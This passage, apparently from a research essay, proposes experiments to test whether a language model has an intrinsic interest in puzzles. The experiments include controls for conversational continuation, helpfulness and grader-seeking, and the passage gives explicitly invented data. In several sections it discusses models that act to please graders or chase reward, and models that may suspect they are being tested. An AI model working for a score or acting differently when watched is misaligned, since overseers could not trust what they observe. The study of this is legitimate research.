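Wang and colleagues reply that training does not obviously explain many of the preferences they found. Companies want to sell models that do tedious work, so they have no reason to teach models to avoid it. But training can have unintended effects, and models learn from text full of complaints about chores. The researchers had no versions of the models from before post-training, so they could not test where the preferences came from.

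A person's reports and choices also have a common source, so the objection is less damaging than it first seems. Comparing the two is useful in humans because they tend to go wrong in different ways. A student may exaggerate their interest on a questionnaire to please the experimenter, but has less reason to feign interest when alone with the puzzle. Similarly, a bias towards the first option can distort a model's choices but can't affect its ratings of one task at a time. If the ratings and choices agree, position bias probably doesn't explain the choices.

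Reports have their own weaknesses, especially sensitivity to wording. Tagliabue and Dung gave models a 42-statement wellbeing questionnaire scored from 42 to 294. Opus 4 averaged 178, but 204 when it had to answer in a block of code. Sonnet 3.7 went from 210 to 253 after reading an unrelated dialogue. Scores varied little within each format, so repeating the questionnaire in the same format would not have revealed the problem. Averaging over several wordings, as Betley and colleagues did with their 0–100 ratings, reduces this sensitivity but does not correct a bias that every wording shares.

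Some models can't provide useful reports. In preliminary tests, most commercial models refused to answer the wellbeing questions 80% to 100% of the time. Tagliabue and Dung attribute this to training against describing AI systems in emotional terms.

A learned character would affect ratings, choices and free behaviour together, so agreement between them can't rule it out. To test its influence, researchers could train one copy of a model to say that it loves number puzzles and another to say that it has no preferences, without giving either any practice at puzzles, and then run the same free-choice test on both. If the first copy persisted longer, its self-description would be affecting its behaviour, and agreement between self-description and behaviour would be weak evidence of interest. Gilg and colleagues found a similar effect with prompts when telling a model "you adore cheese" changed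 its choices between tasks that involved cheese. If both copies persisted equally, the model's behaviour would not depend on that description, and a match between ratings and persistence in the original model would be more informative.

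## What result would count as evidence of intrinsic motivation?

A model may spend most of its free steps on puzzles because it has a habit of helping, because the conversation is full of puzzles, or because it expects a score. No single measurement can rule out all three explanations, but each depends on something researchers can change. They can therefore test which explanation fits by running sessions that differ in one respect at a time.

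### The basic experiment

The model first solves ten number puzzles (activity A) or ten word puzzles (activity B), which the researcher has matched for length, format and difficulty. The instructions promise points for every correct answer in half the sessions of each kind and don't mention points in the other half. Comparing the four groups shows whether the model returns to the activity it has just done, and whether an earlier promise of points changes this once points are no longer offered.

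After the tenth puzzle, all four groups get the same message saying that the work is finished and that nobody will read, use or score anything the model does from now on. The model then has ten steps, which it can use to do more number puzzles or word puzzles, search the web, write in a blank file, or end the session. The options appear in random order. The researcher records the share of the ten steps spent on each option and counts any steps left after an exit as spent on nothing.

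The promise in the message to the model should be true. The researcher could have a program record only which option the model chose at each step and delete everything else. This would also delete the model's written reasoning, which might show signs that it suspects a test, so the researcher could keep the full text of a separate batch of sessions whose message doesn't make that promise. The model may not believe a true message, but a false one could make the problem worse, because later models may learn from accounts of the study that such messages are lies.

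### What each control rules out

A model that continues with number puzzles may be following its own earlier remarks. If it wrote "these are fun, I could do more" during the task, that sentence is still in the text and makes another puzzle more likely. To test this, the researcher replaces the model's solutions with another model's solutions to the same puzzles. Replaying the model's own transcript to a fresh copy would not test this, because the copy would process the same tokens and compute the same probabilities. Ensign and colleagues found that models left conversations more often when a different model had written the earlier replies, so the researcher should make the same swap in the word-puzzle sessions as a control.

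The model begins the usual free period in a new conversation that contains only a short note, such as "You have solved ten number puzzles, and that work is finished." The note records what happened but gives the model no run of puzzles to extend. If the model persisted because it was continuing the pattern of the earlier conversation, most of that persistence should disappear.

The researcher interrupts some sessions halfway through the tenth puzzle to measure how much leaving a task unfinished makes the model continue. In the studies that Ghibellini and Meier pooled, people resumed interrupted tasks about 67% of the time, and individual studies averaged from 36% to 100%. People were less likely to resume a task when the alternative resembled it, perhaps because the alternative substituted for it. A model might likewise do a new number puzzle in place of the one it left. Doing new puzzles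 after an interruption is therefore doubtful evidence of interest, so the main comparison should use sessions in which the model finished all ten.

The researcher also needs to word the free period in several ways, because one phrase can change what a model seems to like. When Tagliabue and Dung invited Claude Opus 4 to talk about anything it wanted, the top keywords in its replies were "liminal" and "spaces", and "consciousness" was not in the top ten. When they asked what it would most like to talk about or work on, "consciousness" came first, with 74 mentions across 100 replies.

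To test for helpfulness, the message in another group says that a teacher will use any puzzles the model solves. This should lead a helpful model to do more puzzles.

To test whether the model is choosing puzzles to please a grader, the researcher can use the method of Højmark and colleagues to train copies of it on invented documents. One copy learns that graders reward number puzzles and users prefer word puzzles, and another learns the reverse. A model working for a grader should choose whatever it believes graders reward, and a helpful model should choose whatever it believes users prefer. A model interested in number puzzles should choose them in both cases. The session need not mention grading. Højmark and colleagues suggest that the method could also measure other tendencies that evaluation awareness normally obscures.

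The researcher can also test the same model before post-training. If this early version already favours number puzzles, helpfulness training is not needed to explain the preference. If the preference appears only after post-training, it could still be an interest, a habit of helping or a habit of earning scores.

A model at this stage makes a poor participant. *Interrupting the Loop* (2026) describes giving such models one opening sentence and no instructions. In most versions, the software blocked the stop signal, so the models had to keep writing for 4,500 tokens. In early trials, models repeated the same four sentences or drifted into website footers and translation tables. A long free period would probably produce similar output. Instead, the researcher could present the session as a written log, stop just before the next choice, and measure the probability the model assigns to each option.

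It would take 192 groups to test every combination of two activities, two reward conditions, three kinds of record (the model's own solutions, another model's, or a note), finished and interrupted work, four wordings and two audiences, not counting the specially trained copies and the early version. Changing one thing at a time is more practical, though it can miss effects that appear only in combination.

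### What each explanation predicts

The table shows how the share of free steps spent on number puzzles should change, compared with sessions in which the model did number puzzles and finished them all:

| What the researcher changes | Interest | Conversational continuation | Unfinished business | Helpfulness | Grader-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model did word puzzles instead | Little change | Large fall | Little change | Fall | Fall |
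| Another model wrote the solutions | Little change | Fall, if the model's own remarks mattered | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Fresh context with a note | Little change | Large fall | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Last puzzle interrupted | Little change | Small rise | Large rise, mostly on the old puzzle | Rise, mostly on the old puzzle | Rise, if finishing seems to earn marks |
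| A teacher will use the puzzles | Little change | Little change | Little change | Rise | Possible rise |
| Graders want number puzzles, users want word puzzles | Little change | Little change | Little change | Fall | Rise |

The unfinished-business explanation predicts little change in most rows because it predicts little persistence to begin with, except when the researcher interrupts a puzzle. The promised reward has no row because persistence might fall after the reward is withdrawn for several reasons. The model might have lost interest, as people seem to, or it might have been working for points.

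A weakness of the design is that interest predicts little change in every row, so a study with too few sessions to detect a change would appear to support interest. The researcher should decide in advance how large a change would matter and run enough sessions to detect it.

### An invented data set

Suppose a researcher runs 100 sessions of each kind and gets these results when there is no promised reward. All the numbers are invented.

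| What came before the free period | Steps on number puzzles | Steps on word puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Model did number puzzles | 46% | 12% |
| Another model's number puzzles | 43% | 12% |
| Note about number puzzles | 31% | 11% |
| Note about word puzzles | 28% | 14% |
| Another model's word puzzles | 26% | 28% |
| Model did word puzzles | 27% | 30% |

Net persistence is 46 − 27 = 19 points for number puzzles and 30 − 12 = 18 for word puzzles. On that measure, the model has no special attachment to either. The controls show more, because they split the 46% into parts:

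46 = 28 (chosen even after a note about word puzzles) + 3 (the note says number puzzles instead) + 12 (the puzzles are in the text) + 3 (the solutions are the model's own)

The same sum for word puzzles is 30 = 11 + 3 + 14 + 2. If the sessions in each group have a standard deviation of 25 points, the 95% margin of error for a difference between two groups is about 7 points either way, so the effects of 2 and 3 points could easily be chance. Having the puzzles in the text adds 14 points for word puzzles and 12 for the other activity, as we would expect from conversational continuation.

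The two activities differ most in the starting figures, 28% and 11%. Even when the only record of earlier work is a note about the other activity, number puzzles have a lead of 17 points. The text of the earlier puzzles cannot explain this lead because the model never saw it. The researcher therefore repeats the fresh-context sessions with the other controls:

| Change | Lead of number puzzles |
|---|---|
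| None | 17 points |
| A teacher will use the puzzles | 19 points |
| Graders want number puzzles, users want word puzzles | 20 points |
| Graders want word puzzles, users want number puzzles | 15 points |
| Three other wordings of the free period | 12, 16 and 21 points |
| Before post-training | 1 point |

The model favoured number puzzles in both the third and fourth rows. A purely helpful model would have favoured word puzzles in the third row, and a pure grader-seeker would have favoured them in the fourth. The lead for number puzzles differs by 5 points between the two rows, with a margin of error of about 10, so beliefs about graders may have some influence but can't account for the whole lead.

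In sessions with the full text, interrupting the last puzzle raises the share of time spent on number puzzles from 46% to 55%, and all of the increase is time spent on the interrupted puzzle. The model tends to finish what it started, but this can't explain its choices when no puzzle was left unfinished. Promising points and then ending them lowers the share from 46% to 44%, which could be chance.

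The evidence for interest is the 17-point lead, not the full 46%, which could be read as the model keeping at its puzzles for nearly half its free time. The lead has little to do with persistence in Deci's sense, because it appears even when there are no puzzles in the conversation. In this model, persistence beyond the lead is mostly an effect of the conversation's text.

### Four claims a positive result might support

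A cleaner result would be a lead like this one with narrower margins of error and no sign of influence from graders or users. People might take it to show any of four things, each of which needs different evidence: that the model has a stable disposition to do number puzzles, that it prefers them, that an interest in them explains its behaviour, or that it enjoys them.

A stable disposition is just a reliable tendency to act in a certain way, and the experiment measures it directly. The tendency should appear in new sessions, under different wordings and with different puzzles of the same kind. Some philosophers would already call such a tendency a desire. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) describe a popular theory that desiring something means being disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true, and they note that even simple artificial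 systems could have desires on this theory.

A preference is a disposition to choose one thing over others, so it requires alternatives. The free period provides these, but the evidence of a preference is stronger if the model will also give something up for what it chooses. Tagliabue and Dung treat trade-offs that fit a consistent ranking as evidence of stable preferences. In some of their sessions, models paid coins to enter rooms. In a free-choice session, the model could give up some of its ten steps instead. The researcher could make each number puzzle take two steps, see whether the model still chooses some, and then increase it to three. A model that prefers number puzzles should give them up gradually and give up word puzzles sooner. Tagliabue and Dung accept that such results would not establish preferences on stricter definitions, which require consciousness or a particular internal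 structure.

To conclude that a model is motivated by interest, a researcher has to show why it makes its choice, because the same behaviour can have different causes. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that earned a reward for collecting a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of a game level. The agent learned to run to the right rather than seek the coin. Its disposition was stable, and anyone watching would have thought it wanted coins, a mistake that moving the coin would reveal.

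The equivalent here is to change one feature of the number puzzles at a time. If the model abandons them when they no longer have a single correct answer, it may have been drawn to certainty. If it persists just as long at copying out columns of digits, its persistence had little to do with puzzles. A model interested in solving them should prefer new puzzles to ones it has already solved, and probably moderately difficult puzzles to trivial ones. Unlike most of the predictions in the table, these hold only if interest visibly affects the model's behavior.

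A model acting from compulsion could still pass some of these tests. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss the philosopher Warren Quinn's example of a man who is disposed to turn on any radio he sees is off, even though nothing about a playing radio appeals to him. They suggest that an action shows real attraction when it comes from reasoning towards one of the agent's basic goals rather than from rote habit. If solving number puzzles is itself one of the model's goals, the model should look for them when they are out of sight. The researcher could test this by leaving the puzzles off the list of options, putting them in a folder that takes a step to open, and seeing whether the model goes to find them.

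Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also consider theories on which a desire is an inner representation that causes behaviour. They argue that some AI agents easily meet this standard because their software stores their goals as sentences. One simulated town included a character described as wanting to hold a Valentine's Day party, and it invited its neighbours. But a goal that a developer has written into the prompt is an instruction, so it isn't evidence of intrinsic motivation. In a free-choice session, the researcher would have to look for the desire in the model's internal activity. Gilg and colleagues did this with Gemma and found a pattern that predicted its choices and changed them when strengthened. If weakening such a pattern removed the 17-point lead but left the model equally good at number puzzles, that would be much better evidence of a motive than behaviour alone.

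None of this evidence can establish that the model enjoys the puzzles. On some theories that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe, pleasure is a particular feeling or a quality that pleasant experiences share. On others, an experience is pleasant if the person having it wants it or is pleased by it. A preference might count as wanting, but on either kind of theory the model can enjoy the puzzles only if it has experiences. A model that feels something while solving a puzzle could make exactly the same choices as one that feels nothing, so the shares in the tables could not distinguish them. Internal measurements would have the same problem unless researchers knew which internal patterns go with experience in a machine.

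Persistence doesn't establish enjoyment even in people, as Ryan, Koestner and Deci showed in *Ego-involved persistence* (1991). But psychologists can at least assume that their participants sometimes enjoy things. Tagliabue and Dung point out that AI systems share no brain structure or evolutionary history with animals, so a welfare measure that works in animals may measure something else in a model.

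They also argue that if models are capable of welfare at all, tests like theirs are more likely to miss a state that exists than to detect one that doesn't. For free-choice persistence, that seems right only with the controls in place. An uncontrolled test would produce many false positives, since helpfulness, grader-seeking and the text in its context can all keep a model working on its puzzles. With the controls, a negative result is harder to interpret than a positive one, because a model trained to stop promptly may leave an activity it would otherwise choose.

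### Does learning from reward rule out intrinsic motivation?

In the invented data, the preference for number puzzles appeared only after post-training. A critic could argue that if the model does number puzzles because they earned high scores, its motivation is extrinsic, and so is any other motivation that comes from reward.

This argument confuses how a tendency arose with what it is for. The agent in the coin game learned from coins but did not pursue them. Similarly, a model might have come to favour number puzzles because of scores without now doing them for scores. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of several motives that could do equally well in training. *Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to study when training favours reasoning about reward over behaviour that earns reward without it. In that model, more varied training favoured reasoning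 about reward. Finding out whether a trained model works for a score therefore requires a test, such as comparing the copies with different beliefs about graders.

Human interests also originate in selection. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that nature doesn't define a reward for organisms, so evolution must have given them preferences of their own. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) showed in a simulation how this can happen. The agents lived on a six-by-six grid with two boxes. A closed box could contain food, which escaped soon after the box opened, so an agent had to open the box and eat immediately. In one version, each agent lived for 20,000 steps, with no food for the first 10,000.

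The researchers looked for the rewards that would lead an agent to eat as much as possible over its lifetime. They tried 54,000 reward functions, which are rules that give the agent a number for each situation it is in. The agent learned by trial and error to get higher numbers. The rule that led to the most eating rewarded eating, but it also favoured opening boxes, because it gave a hungry agent −0.01 when a box was half open and a larger penalty, −0.05, otherwise. Agents with this rule opened boxes throughout the first half of their lives, when doing so never produced food, and were ready to eat as soon as food appeared. Choosing the reward function by how much agents ate had produced agents that found opening boxes rewarding in itself.

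A later experiment in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, found a larger effect. Food appeared in places the agent couldn't see from a distance. Agents rewarded only for eating got stuck and had an average fitness of about 1, while agents that moved at random averaged about 61. Agents with the best reward rule, which mostly rewarded actions they had not taken recently, averaged about 409. Singh and colleagues conclude that intrinsic and extrinsic motivation both come from selection and differ only in degree. The rewards we call intrinsic, such as those of play, are less directly connected to reproductive success.

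This is a good reply to the general objection. If motivation were extrinsic because selection produced it, nobody would have intrinsic motivation, not even children who play for fun. Deci's definition also allowed intrinsic motivation to be learned. But the comparison with evolution shows only that a trained model could be intrinsically motivated, and it is unclear whether post-training resembles evolution or learning within a lifetime, which weakens the comparison.

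In the simulations, selection acted on what the agent found rewarding, and the agent then learned how to behave. Post-training adjusts the model's behaviour directly, which is closer to a rat learning to press a lever for food. Singh and colleagues distinguish intrinsic reward from reward that an animal has learned to associate with food or another basic need, partly because learned rewards fade unless the animal keeps getting the food, while the appeal of exploring does not. Researchers can't classify a released model's habits this way, because its weights are fixed, so no habit can fade between sessions.

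Relative to a single session, though, post-training resembles evolution, because it happened beforehand and left the model with tendencies that now persist without a score. Neither comparison fits well enough to decide the question.

Engineers choose the rewards for AI systems. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) contrasts this with theories that trace an animal's rewards to its need to keep its body in balance. A language model has no body, so it lacks that source of motivation. This lack matters less for intrinsic motivation than for hunger or thirst, because bodily needs could not explain why animals explore and play.

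On Singh and colleagues' account, motivation is less intrinsic the more directly selection rewarded it. The number puzzles in the invented example would then be a poor choice of activity, because programs score many similar problems during post-training. A type of puzzle that the researcher invented after the model's training would be better. If the model still preferred it to a matched alternative, practice at that type of puzzle could not explain the preference, but a broader habit of solving anything with a checkable answer could.
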